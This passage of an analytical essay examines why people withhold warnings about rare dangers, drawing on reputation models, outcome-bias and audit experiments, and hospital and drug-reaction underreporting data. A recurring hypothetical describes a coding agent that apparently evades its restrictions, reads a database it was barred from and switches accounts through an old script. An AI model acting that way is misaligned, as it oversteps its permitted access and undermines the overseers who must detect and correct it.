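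People also lose less reputation for staying silent about a danger when others knew of it too. In the earlier example, an engineer lost 3 units of reputation for a false alarm and 8 for a discovered miss. An engineer who alone knew of the danger had a 25% threshold for warning if a miss was certain to be discovered. If ten people knew and split the blame equally, each would lose 0.8 units for staying silent, and the threshold would rise to 63%. Anyone who raised a false alarm would still lose all 3 units.

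The first person to speak also takes a risk that later ones avoid. Suppose two engineers share a suspicion, and management upholds 30% of warnings from one person but 80% of warnings from two. Each warner gains 2 units if the warning is upheld and loses 3 if it is rejected. An engineer who warns alone can expect to lose 1.5 units, while two who warn together can expect to gain 1 each. Neither should speak unless they are at least 60% sure that the other will, so two sensible people with good evidence may both wait.

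Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, found a similar dependence in a model of victims deciding whether to report an abuser. When a conviction brings a heavy punishment, each victim is more willing to report if others do. Reports can then carry almost no information, because they depend partly on what people expect others to do.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

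Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the expert's report cannot change what happens. But a safety warning is meant to prevent harm, and when it succeeds, the warner can lose credit because the predicted harm never occurred.

Let *h* be the share of real dangers that listeners avert after a warning. If an averted danger looks like a false alarm, and nobody would have discovered the miss, then the warner gets credit with probability *p*(1 − *h*) instead of *p*. The warning threshold becomes:

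*p* > *c* / [(*b* + *c*)(1 − *h*)]

Staff have less reason to report dangers when their organization is better at responding to them. With a penalty ratio of one-third, the threshold is 25% if warnings never prevent anything and 50% if they prevent half of the real dangers. If they prevent three-quarters, the threshold is 100%, so even a warner who is certain only breaks even.

An inquiry can solve this problem if investigators find the danger before it does harm. If they establish that the coding agent was deliberately evading its restrictions, the engineer gets the credit even though no user was harmed. Giving credit is much harder when the company responds by canceling a release, because nobody then learns what the model would have done once customers were using it.

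### Why some penalty is useful

In the original model of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the sender cares about what the listener does, not about looking competent. Sending a message carries no direct penalty, but messages can still convey some information if the two have similar enough interests. Otherwise, the listener has no reason to believe them.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, describe the worry that employees at risk of dismissal will file weak reports to protect their jobs. Under the reasonable-belief standard in US and British law, protection often continues after an inquiry finds no wrongdoing. Mechtenberg and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment that protection increased reporting but made prosecutors less responsive to reports.

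The earlier example of 1,000 suspicious cases shows how this could happen. Under society's payoffs, staff gave 227 warnings, of which 84, or 37%, were correct. If people with other motives add 400 groundless reports, the share falls to 13%. An investigator who thinks an inquiry is worthwhile only when more than 20% of warnings are correct would have followed up all the original warnings but will now follow up none, so the 84 real dangers that staff reported go uninvestigated.

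Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction*, also worry that good reports get lost among poor ones. They argue that *qui tam* cases, in which a whistleblower sues on the government's behalf, screen out poor reports better than a system of sending tips to an agency.

When the danger is unlikely, a penalty for being wrong poorly separates careful warners from people who invent concerns. Someone who invents a concern that has a 1% chance of being true will be wrong 99 times in 100, and a careful engineer with a 10% suspicion will be wrong 90 times in 100. Any penalty large enough to deter the inventor will come close to deterring the engineer, unless the engineer also expects a large reward for being right. A penalty for warning without evidence separates them much better, because only the engineer has a log to show.

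### How strongly investigators should respond

Suppose a company's safety office opens an inquiry only when someone reports a problem. When an inquiry opens, a manager knows that someone made a report, and may know who if only one engineer had the log showing the problem. The manager can therefore threaten to punish that engineer if an inquiry opens. The engineer stays silent, and the office has no report to act on.

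Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model whistleblowing as a game between an investigator, a possible wrongdoer and a possible whistleblower. They find that investigators who respond too sharply to reports stop whistleblowers from reporting. Investigators can do better by not pursuing some reports and by opening some inquiries without a report, so that an inquiry reveals less about who spoke.

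For instance, a manager might think there is a 10% chance that the engineer has made a report. If the office investigates 60% of reported cases and 20% of the others, the start of an inquiry raises that chance only to 25%. The drawback is that three-quarters of the inquiries begin without a report, and 40% of reports lead to no inquiry. Chassang and Padró i Miquel were concerned with retaliation, but the same uncertainty would also help protect people who raise false alarms, because when an inquiry finds nothing, nobody can be sure that anyone raised the alarm. Pei and Strulovici also favor a milder response. They suggest reducing the punishment for a convicted wrongdoer, which makes each accuser less dependent on others coming forward.

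The right response also depends on why people report, which investigators rarely know. *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) compares employees who report to clear their conscience, to benefit society or because they are disgruntled. In general, the best policy is neither to pursue every complaint nor to impose the largest possible penalties on wrongdoers, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing. Motives plausibly matter because an employee who wants a clear conscience may report whatever happens next, while one who wants to prevent harm will stop reporting if nobody acts. A disgruntled employee has more reason to report if every complaint is sure to cause the employer trouble.

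### Scoring warners on their probabilities

In an essay on crying wolf, Katja Grace proposes that listeners keep detailed records of the predictions a person or movement makes and score them carefully, instead of denouncing the warner whenever a danger fails to appear. Grace worries that habitual alarmists can otherwise keep excusing themselves by saying that each danger was unlikely.

If someone gives ten warnings, each at 10%, and one comes true, their record matches their stated probabilities exactly. Counting false alarms still makes them wrong nine times out of ten. A *scoring rule* instead compares each stated probability with the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to what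 happened. Lower totals are better for both. The table shows how other people would have scored on the same ten cases.

| Probability stated each time | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.70 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 3.25 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 3.62 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 6.93 |
| 90% | 7.30 | 20.83 |

Both rules are *proper*, meaning people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Under the Brier rule, someone who believes the probability is *p* and states *r* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)² on each warning, which is lowest, and so best, when *r* equals *p*. Shading the stated probability toward what listeners expect makes the expected score worse, and so does exaggerating it.

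The choice of scoring rule matters when dangers are rare. Suppose one of ten possible dangers turns out to be real. Under the Brier score, a person who gave each danger a 10% chance receives a total penalty of 0.90, barely better than the 1.00 for a person who dismissed all ten. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called a real danger impossible, so it fits better where misses are much worse than false alarms.

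A score changes behavior only if people care about it more than about the general impression they make. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that explicit payments could restore honest reporting, and that tying the payments to outcomes could make this cheaper. A company would also have to ask every reviewer for a probability before any of them heard the others' views. Otherwise it would score only those who chose to speak, and silence would remain the safe choice. If the four reviewers in the earlier example had each privately written down a number, nobody would have had to warn first, and the three alarming findings would have been on record.

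Rare dangers may produce too few outcomes to score warnings against, depending on how rare they are. If someone's warnings of a 10% chance of harm are accurate and independent, the chance that none of them comes true falls below 5% after 29 warnings. A team that reviews suspicious logs every week could collect that many in a year. Reaching the same threshold takes 299 warnings at 1% and nearly 3,000 at 0.1%. Warnings about AI are often not independent, since ten warnings about one model may all rest on the same assumption. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, no record of outcomes will show whether 1% was the right probability.

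Warners can still make predictions that resolve sooner. The engineer could give a probability that the agent will use the old script again in a fresh test, that the script will switch accounts when no agent is involved, or that an independent investigator will conclude that the evasion was deliberate. All three can be checked within weeks, and the second would directly test the innocent explanation. An inquiry can still answer such questions when a warning has prevented the harm. A good record on them is evidence that someone reads logs well, but much weaker evidence that they can tell a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance.

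## Experiments on blame for mistaken warnings

In the reputation models, listeners think less of a mistaken warner because the mistake is evidence of poor judgment. But even when experimenters remove that reason by telling people everything the decision-maker knew, people rate the same decision lower if it turns out badly. In other experiments, people expect blame for a false alarm and say they would be less willing to warn under their own name. Auditing researchers disagree about whether supervisors penalize auditors whose inquiries find nothing or only reward those whose inquiries find something, and the warning threshold depends heavily on which is true. Most of the experiments use imagined cases, so they are better evidence that fear of blame discourages warnings than of how many warnings it prevents.

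### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from 3 for clearly correct to −3 for incorrect and inexcusable. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

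Across seven such pairs of cases, the successful decision scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated it higher in 44% of comparisons, lower in 9%, and the same in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. This study was one of a series of five, in which students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

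Baron and Hershey note that taking outcomes into account isn't always a mistake. A manager who never saw the engineer's log can reasonably treat a false alarm as a sign that the log was less worrying than the engineer claimed. The bias is whatever influence the outcome still has on the manager's judgment when the manager knows everything the engineer knew. In an office, it would add to that reasonable inference and to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe after an event that it was more predictable than it was. A manager who learns that the script had a bug may feel that anyone could have guessed it.

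One explanation for outcome bias is that a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death in surgery brings the 8% risk to mind, even for someone trying to ignore the death. After a false alarm, people can see the delayed release and the wasted hours, but they can only imagine the harm that might have happened.

The students may also have judged failure more harshly when someone had decided for others. In the surgery cases, failure lowered the average rating by 0.83 points when the physician had made the choice, but by only 0.48 when the patient had. Someone who issues a warning is more like the physician, since other people bear the burden of the response. With only 20 students, though, the difference could be due to chance.

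Caviola and colleagues found the same bias in judgments about warnings. People considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the danger did not occur than if it did, and so did a sample of judges and lawyers. Under a reasonable-belief standard, these professionals would have to ignore the outcome. They were answering a survey rather than deciding a case with the legal test in front of them, but legal training evidently doesn't remove the bias.

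### Warning in public and warning anonymously

That finding comes from one of ten studies (5,342 participants in total) in which Caviola and colleagues examined why people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters. The University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published the research as a working paper in 2024. The March 2025 CV of one coauthor (Lewis, 2025) lists no journal version, though it includes a related paper, *Communicating Tail-Risk Credibly*, that *Nature Climate Change* had invited for revision.

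In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that a virus capable of killing millions of people would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus emerged and there was no vaccine, millions would die. If it never emerged, the money spent on the vaccine would be wasted.

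The warning was well worth giving, because even if "millions" meant only two million, a 5% chance of saving them would save 100,000 lives on average, at a cost of $100,000 each. The researchers told half the participants that a warning would carry their name and the other half that it would be anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take it seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to warn was 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame was 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

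The 0.69-point difference in willingness to warn is modest. Given the sample size and the reported p-value (below .001), it is probably a little over a third of a standard deviation. If so, a random person from the anonymous group would be more willing to warn than a random person from the public group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Publicity changed worry about blame nearly twice as much as it changed willingness to warn, so many participants seem to have been worried but inclined to warn anyway.

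Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, the difference must come from publicity. Fear of being wrong may not explain all of it, since anonymity also removes the credit for a correct warning and protects people from retaliation. The lost credit should matter little at these odds. If a correct warning raised an expert's reputation as much as a false alarm lowered it, an expert with a 5% suspicion would still expect to lose 19 times as much as they gained. Retaliation is harder to rule out, since a participant might imagine angry messages from strangers whether or not the virus appears.

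### Why unlikely dangers are harder to warn about

If people fear being wrong, they should want anonymity most when the danger will probably not occur. Three further studies compared an unlikely, severe danger with a likely, milder one. In the first, people imagined a storm that might strike within three months. The expected death toll was almost the same, at 1 million for the unlikely storm and 990,000 for the likely one.

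| Participants | Unlikely, severe danger | Likely, milder danger | What they rated | Average, unlikely | Average, likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | 1% chance of a storm that kills 100 million | 99% chance of a storm that kills 1 million | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| The same 539 | As above | As above | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 elected local officials in the US | 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue | 99% chance of losing $1 million | Preference for signing the warning, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 4.14 |
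| 500 AI researchers | An unlikely but major AI risk | A likely but smaller AI risk | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

The differences are all in the predicted direction and all under one point. In the storm study, anonymity would have cost a quarter of a month's income, so people who said they would pay were claiming to care about both giving the warning and keeping their name off it. However, nobody actually had to pay.

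Participants in the storm and revenue studies had to imagine that they were going to warn, and could choose only whether to do so under their own name, so the studies did not measure whether people would stay silent. The officials imagined writing an article for the local newspaper about a threat that nobody else knew of. Even when the loss was unlikely, their average answer leaned toward signing the article. Elected officials may be unusually comfortable with publicity, or may want credit from voters, so their answers are a poor guide to what a junior engineer would do.

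Caviola and colleagues also ran the storm study in Mandarin with 381 Chinese participants. They were more worried about blame than the Americans, and more willing to pay for anonymity whether the storm was likely or unlikely. The researchers suggest that China's more collectivist culture may make people care more about what others think, but a comparison of two countries can't establish that. Chinese participants might also have been thinking of punishment by the authorities, which would explain why they wanted anonymity even when the storm was 99% certain.

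The AI researchers had all published at leading machine learning conferences. They considered risks such as job losses, the suffering of AI systems and catastrophic events, and imagined warning society and the government over the next five years. They compared two risks that were equally important to prepare for, and expected more criticism for raising the unlikely one. Of all the studies, this one has the participants most like the people who might warn about AI, but it measured only worry and doesn't show how many of the 500 would have kept quiet.

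The comparison is also hard to interpret because the less likely danger was always the more severe one, which was necessary to make the two warnings equally worthwhile. Someone who warns of 100 million deaths may expect ridicule because the claim is so extreme, even before anyone can tell whether it is true. AI researchers who talk about catastrophe may expect the same. People face this kind of criticism for holding an unpopular view, even if they later prove right. It can also fade as opinion changes, so the worry that researchers reported by 2024 may differ from what they would report now. A study that varied the probability while keeping the harm the same could separate the fear of ridicule from the fear of blame for a false alarm, though the warnings would then no longer be equally worth giving.

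### Relying on one's own judgment

According to Caviola and colleagues, people are most reluctant to warn when listeners will hold them responsible for the estimate. In their fifth study, people were much more likely to warn about an unlikely, large-scale danger if others had already done so. This agrees with the reason speaking first is risky in the reputation models.

The researchers then showed in a simulation that differences of opinion can start a cascade of warnings. For example, five experts might put the chance of some danger at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 30%. Each will give the first warning only if their own estimate is at least 20%, but that threshold drops to 8% after one warning, 6% after two, 4% after three and 2% after four. The expert at 30% speaks, which is enough for the one at 8% to speak, and so on until all five have warned. If all five had put the chance at 10%, the average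 of their estimates, none would have spoken.

The same cascade would occur if the expert at 30% had misread the evidence. Listeners who hear five warnings may then think five people independently reached the same alarming conclusion, when four of them consider the danger unlikely and spoke partly because it had become safe. An open letter with many signatures has the same weakness unless the signers give their own estimates.

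People were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence of the danger. If an asteroid is visible in the sky, listeners have little reason to question the judgment of the person who points it out, even if it misses the Earth, because they can see it too. Penalties already suppress warnings most when evidence is weak, and evidence that is hard to share may add to the problem. If two engineers both believe there is a 20% chance of danger, one because of a test that anyone can rerun and the other because of long experience with how models behave, the second has more to fear from a false alarm.

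The case of the engineer with the suspicious log falls somewhere in between. Anyone can confirm that the agent read a database it was barred from, but the 5% chance of deliberate evasion is the engineer's own estimate. Putting the database access first would make the report more like pointing at an asteroid, because it would open with something others can check.

Stating the probability helps too. When a danger never occurred, participants in the ninth study considered the person who had warned of it more trustworthy and less blameworthy if that person had said how likely it was. The villagers in the parable ignored the boy's estimate of a 5% chance of a wolf, but the study suggests that real listeners give at least some credit for such estimates. However, the result concerns the warner's reputation afterwards. A manager might decide that a 5% chance isn't worth investigating and still think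 well of the engineer who reported it.

### Auditors who investigate and find nothing

Auditors check a company's accounts for *misstatements*, meaning errors or fraud that make the accounts misleading. They are supposed to exercise *professional skepticism*, which includes following up on inconsistent evidence. A junior auditor might notice, for example, that a company's reported sales have doubled while its deliveries have stayed flat. Investigating takes extra hours and may annoy the client, and the explanation may be innocent. Researchers can therefore use audit firms to study how supervisors treat a reasonable suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

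*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, 2019) summarizes a 2016 study by Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart. The researchers kept a junior auditor's judgments and actions the same and varied only whether the inquiry found a misstatement. Supervisors rated the auditor lower when it did not. Since the auditor had behaved appropriately in both cases, the researchers concluded that evaluations may discourage the skepticism that firms and regulators say they want.

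Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, report that the effect appeared even when the junior kept the supervisor informed during the inquiry, and even when the evaluators themselves had approved it. In principle, a supervisor who approves an inquiry shares responsibility for it and knows why it looked worthwhile. But a manager who lets the engineer spend a week on the log may still be disappointed if the engineer finds only a bug.

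Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the effect again in three studies, reported in a research note with the same main title, *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*. Additional testing usually takes an audit over its budget, and supervisors might mark a junior down for the overrun without thinking about its cause. As a remedy, the researchers tried formally recording in the audit's budget file that the extra hours were due to skeptical judgments and actions. This did not reduce the effect. Either the supervisors already understood why the audit had gone over budget, or a note in a file was too weak to change how they felt about it.

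The audit studies have some advantages over the virus and storm scenarios, because the raters knew the kind of work they were judging and the effect held up in repeated tests. But the junior in these experiments made an inquiry and reported the result, whereas someone who gives a warning often asks other people to do the work. A supervisor may be more annoyed by a false alarm that took up the whole team's week.

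### A penalty or a missed reward

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues studied the same effect in two experiments with practicing auditors. They separated the decision to investigate, what the investigation found, and the budget overrun it caused, which usually occur together. Auditors who found a misstatement again received higher evaluations than those who did not. This was because supervisors rewarded the successful auditors, and they did not penalize the unsuccessful ones, even for going over budget.

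The disagreement is about the point of comparison. A one-point gap between evaluations of successful and unsuccessful inquiries doesn't show how an auditor who never investigated would have been rated. In the invented ratings below, a successful inquiry is always rated one point higher than an unsuccessful one, and an auditor who doesn't investigate always receives a 5. The example assumes that supervisors never discover a misstatement the auditor ignored.

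| Rating if the inquiry finds nothing | Rating if it finds a misstatement | Penalty ratio | Threshold for investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 4.25 | 5.25 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 5 | infinite | 100% |

In the first row, an auditor who cares about their rating should investigate every suspicion, however slight. In the last row, investigating never improves the rating, even if a misstatement is certain. The same one-point gap is therefore compatible with any threshold for investigating. Marshall and colleagues' results resemble the first row, and they conclude that auditors benefit from skepticism.

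Both sides agree that successful inquiries get better ratings, so repeating the original finding cannot settle this dispute. An experiment that isolates the decision to investigate would better test whether there is a penalty. The audit research therefore supports a penalty on false alarms less strongly than its usual description suggests, but it still shows that supervisors rate the same conduct differently depending on its result.

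The evidence on outcome bias has the same limitation. It shows that judges and lawyers rate a warning lower when the danger fails to appear, but not that they would rate silence any higher. The experiment with colored balls did compare both choices, and it found a penalty for false alarms. But its reporters had to name a color, so those who hid a bad sign made a claim that could be proved wrong, unlike an engineer who says nothing about a log.

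Even if supervisors don't mark anyone down, an auditor who investigates may still face late nights and an awkward conversation with the client. These burdens are minor compared with a lost promotion, but they can outweigh a large reward if investigations rarely succeed. If an auditor has a 5% chance of finding a misstatement and would gain one rating point for finding it, the expected gain is a twentieth of a point, and the auditor should stop investigating once the trouble outweighs that.

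Staff also act on the evaluations they expect, which may be harsher than the ones they would get. If Marshall and colleagues are right, some auditors may hold back for fear of a penalty that doesn't exist. Telling them so might help. Paying them to be skeptical is less certain to help, since Shipman (2021) describes three experiments in which rewarding fruitless inquiries could make auditors less skeptical later.

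Auditors' reports about their own work suggest that the consequences of silence matter too. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey by Westermann and others (2015) in which auditors said that inspections and reviews that held them accountable for quality increased their skepticism, while pressure to stay within a time budget reduced it. In the payoff model, the possibility that an inspector might discover an ignored misstatement increases the gain from investigating, because the auditor avoids blame. A tight time budget increases the downside of investigating. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how strong either effect is.

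### From ratings to withheld warnings

None of these ratings translates directly into a number of lost warnings, as the virus study shows. Its p-value is consistent with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If we assume, for a rough calculation, that the answers follow a bell curve, the averages imply different numbers of lost warnings depending on how willing people must say they are before they would really act.

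| Rating above which people would really warn | Warn in public | Warn anonymously | Share of anonymous warnings lost in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 74% | About a sixth |
| 6 | 22% | 35% | About a third |

On either assumption, publicity deters 12 or 13 people in every 100 from giving a warning. Removing the fear of blame would fix only part of the underreporting, because 26 to 65 people in every 100 would stay silent even if they were anonymous. They may doubt that a 5% danger justifies spending $10 billion, or they may dislike alarming people.

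Real warners could be either more or less sensitive to blame than these participants. A person rating an imaginary warning has no career at stake and no manager to face, so the study may understate the effect. But the instructions drew attention to whether the warning would be public, which a scientist worried about an actual virus might hardly think about, so the study may instead overstate it. Participants were also guaranteed that decision-makers would take an anonymous warning seriously. Few real warners have that guarantee, and someone who expects an unsigned message to go unread has less reason to send it.

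The experiment with colored balls used real but small payments. Evaluators who were trusting made reporters more honest only in the condition where a warning was more likely to be right than wrong. Most reasonable warnings about rare dangers are more likely to be wrong, so more trusting listeners may not be enough to get people to give such warnings.

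## Hospital and drug-safety reporting

Experiments with imagined warnings can show that fear of blame makes people hesitate, but they can't measure how many real dangers go unreported. Researchers come closest to measuring this in medicine, because hospitals keep a record of each patient's care whether or not anyone files a safety report. Researchers can search those records for harm and check how much of it staff reported. In American hospitals in 2008, staff reported about one harmful event in seven. For harmful reactions to drugs, the share reported is usually estimated at 6 to 10%. Fear of being wrong probably accounts for some of the missing reports, but many health workers don't regard the harm as something to report, or don't know that a reporting scheme exists.

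### Counting misses from patient records

Hospital staff keep test results, prescriptions and notes in a patient's record so that they can treat the patient. An order for an antidote or a sudden transfer to intensive care can reveal harm even if nobody called it harm at the time.

The most detailed American figures come from *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The department runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. The office randomly sampled 780 of the roughly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses searched the patients' records for signs of harm, using a version of the Global Trigger Tool, a standard checklist. The office also flagged patients who had acquired a new diagnosis in the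 hospital or returned within 30 days. Physicians then read the records of the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 harmful events. The office asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had reports of 40 of them, or 14%.

Staff did no better with the worst cases, reporting only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. The unreported deaths included four from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. The type of event seems to have mattered more than its severity, since staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Hospitals often train staff to report falls, and a fall is hard to mistake for anything else, so either could explain the difference. Clear evidence isn't always enough, though. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of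 the office's studies, includes a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and hospitalization.

The 86% of events without a report include some that hospital staff had no evidence to report. According to hospital administrators, symptoms appeared only after the patient went home in 5% of all events. The office also requested the reports two years after the events, and hospitals might have lost some or been unwilling to release them, so the true reporting rate could be higher than 14%. It could also be lower, because a record review can't find harm that the record doesn't show.

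A record review starts from cases of harm, so it counts the harms that staff did and didn't report, but not false alarms. Without the false-alarm rate, it is hard to tell why staff reported only 14% of harmful cases. If they also reported 14% of harmless cases, they couldn't tell the two apart (a d′ of 0). If they reported only 0.1% of harmless cases, d′ would be about 2, meaning they read the evidence fairly well but reported only when it was very strong. Better evidence or training would address the first problem, and a lower threshold for reporting would address the second.

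### More harm captured ten years later

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) repeated the record review for Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found that 25% had suffered harm, compared with 27% ten years earlier. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) then traced what hospitals knew about these events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals gave information on 266 events. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and HHS OIG could not tell about the other 16%.

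The study that found 86% counted reports in incident reporting systems, while the later study that found 49% counted events in any system that hospitals used to look for harm. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. TechTarget, a trade news site, describes the drop from 86% to 49% as a sign that hospitals have become better at capturing and reporting harm, but a hospital can detect more harm even if its staff are as reluctant to report as before. An AI company that automatically scans its agents' logs could do the same, as long as someone acts on the results.

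Hospitals often did not investigate events or make changes in response. In the later study, HHS OIG could tell for 48 captured events whether the hospital had investigated the causes. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. In the earlier study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events but changed a policy after only five. Staff who see reports lead to few changes have less to gain from filing another, which raises their penalty ratio.

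HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report to outside authorities 15 of the 94 events their own systems had captured, and that hospitals reported five of those 15. A failure to detect the harm can't explain why the other ten went unreported.

### Why hospital staff did not report

In the 2012 study, HHS OIG asked hospitals to explain each missing report. Administrators believed that staff had not considered 62% of all events reportable. They most often said that nobody had made an obvious error, that the harm was an expected side effect, or that it was slight. Another 25% of events were of a type that staff usually reported. Administrators suspected that in these cases staff had been short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report.

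If the administrators were right, fear of being wrong could explain at most the 25% of all events, or 29% of the unreported ones. But they were guessing at other people's motives two years later, and a nurse who kept quiet to avoid looking foolish would have had little reason to tell them. Staff who don't see an event as reportable may also be applying a high threshold for reporting. A nurse who reports only obvious errors stays silent about uncertain ones, whether from fear or from misunderstanding the rules.

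The same doubt applies to the later study. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Fierce Healthcare. One reason events were missed, according to TechTarget, was that harm was hard to tell from the patient's underlying disease, which is a problem of weak evidence as much as of willingness to report.

### Reporting suspected drug reactions

Drug safety depends on people reporting suspicions. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist who thinks a drug has harmed a patient can report it without proof to a national center, which looks for patterns across many reports. A single mistaken report does little damage, so a low threshold for reporting makes sense. *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals* (Kiguba, Karamagi and colleagues, 2014) describes a case where reporting helped. Ugandan surgeons had described children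 with muscle damage after injections of the malaria drug quinine, and the press reported cases of paralysis. Uganda's drug-safety center investigated, and in 2010 the country changed its recommended injection site from the buttock to the thigh.

*Perceptions of doctors to adverse drug reaction reporting in a teaching hospital* (Oshikoya and Awobusuyi, 2009) cites the common estimate that health workers report only 6 to 10% of adverse drug reactions. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir, described in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022), similarly found a median underreporting rate of 94% across studies. Hazell and Shakir compared the number of reports with the number of reactions that researchers found or expected from monitoring patients in hospitals and general practices. The rate in any particular hospital or country could be quite different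 from the median.

Even unmistakable reactions often go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin comes away in sheets. Aung and colleagues cite a Canadian study of 674 cases over six years. The national monitoring program received reports of only 4% of them. Doctors may have been unsure which drug was responsible, but they could hardly have doubted that something was wrong. Australian researchers found much higher reporting rates for other severe reactions. One hospital reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions, and a group of hospitals reported 44% of 222 cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, after patients took antimicrobial drugs. The anaphylaxis study counted reports to the hospitals' own systems, which staff may find easier to use than a national program.

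### Inman's list of reasons

The British drug-safety specialist Bill Inman's list of reasons why doctors don't report drug reactions is sometimes called the "seven deadly sins". López-González and colleagues later reviewed studies from around the world to see which of these reasons researchers had linked to underreporting. The table pairs Inman's reasons with the review's results. Most of the definitions come from Oshikoya and Awobusuyi, and the results are as Aung and colleagues report them.

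| Reason | What it means | Share of studies linking it to underreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Believing that only serious or unexpected reactions need a report | 95% |
| Lethargy | Lacking time or interest, or putting the report off | 77% |
| Diffidence | Being reluctant to report a mere suspicion, for fear of looking foolish | 72% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case can't add to medical knowledge | 67% |
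| Complacency | Believing that serious reactions are already known when a drug goes on sale | 47% |
| Fear | Worrying about lawsuits or official inquiries | 24% |

Inman also listed the wish for payment and the ambition to publish one's own case series, which seem to matter less. López-González and colleagues added insecurity, the belief that it is nearly impossible to tell whether a drug caused a reaction, and found it in 67% of studies.

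These percentages are shares of studies. The 72% for diffidence means that 72% of studies linked it to underreporting, not that 72% of doctors are afraid of looking foolish or that this fear causes 72% of underreporting. A study counts the same whether diffident doctors reported slightly less than others or almost nothing. The percentages add up to far more than 100% because many studies found several reasons.

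The labels can also mislead, because the 24% for "fear" concerns lawsuits and inquiries, which a doctor might face even if the report were correct. Fear of being wrong falls mainly under "diffidence", but researchers don't always measure diffidence as fear. Oshikoya and Awobusuyi, for example, define it as a belief that one should report a reaction only when certain that the drug caused it. A doctor may hold that belief because they fear ridicule, misunderstand the rules, or feel that signing a doubtful claim is unprofessional. Only the fear of ridicule is a response to a penalty for false alarms.

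### What health workers say stops them

In some surveys, fear of being wrong is the leading reason for not reporting. Oshikoya and Awobusuyi gave questionnaires to 120 doctors at a teaching hospital in Lagos, Nigeria, and 99 replied. Concern that the report might be wrong was the most common of nine possible deterrents, and 47.5% agreed that it might discourage them. Lack of time, combined with the belief that a single report would make little difference, came second with 37.4%.

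Removing this concern would probably have changed little on its own, however, because 67 of the 99 doctors did not know about the national reporting form. Only two of the 99 had ever sent one in.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Factors of Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions among Community Pharmacists*, surveyed 1,001 pharmacists in South Korea. Although 87% had come across an adverse drug reaction, only 29% had ever reported one. Uncertainty about the cause was an obstacle to reporting for 73%, but more said the obstacle was that the reaction was already well known (82%) or not serious (78%). Of the pharmacists who agreed with at least six of the 11 obstacles, 18% had reported a reaction, compared with 44% of those who agreed with three or fewer. This comparison doesn't show how much uncertainty about the cause affected reporting, because the 11 obstacles included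 others, such as lack of payment.

In Ghana, practical problems were more important. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* (Osei, Nortey and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 210 pharmacists. Of these, 92 had seen a patient with a drug reaction in the past year, but only 15 of the 92 had reported it. Among all pharmacists who had made no report, 83% blamed a lack of forms and 22% blamed uncertainty about the cause. Ghana's regulator had already told pharmacists at workshops that they could report a reaction without establishing its cause.

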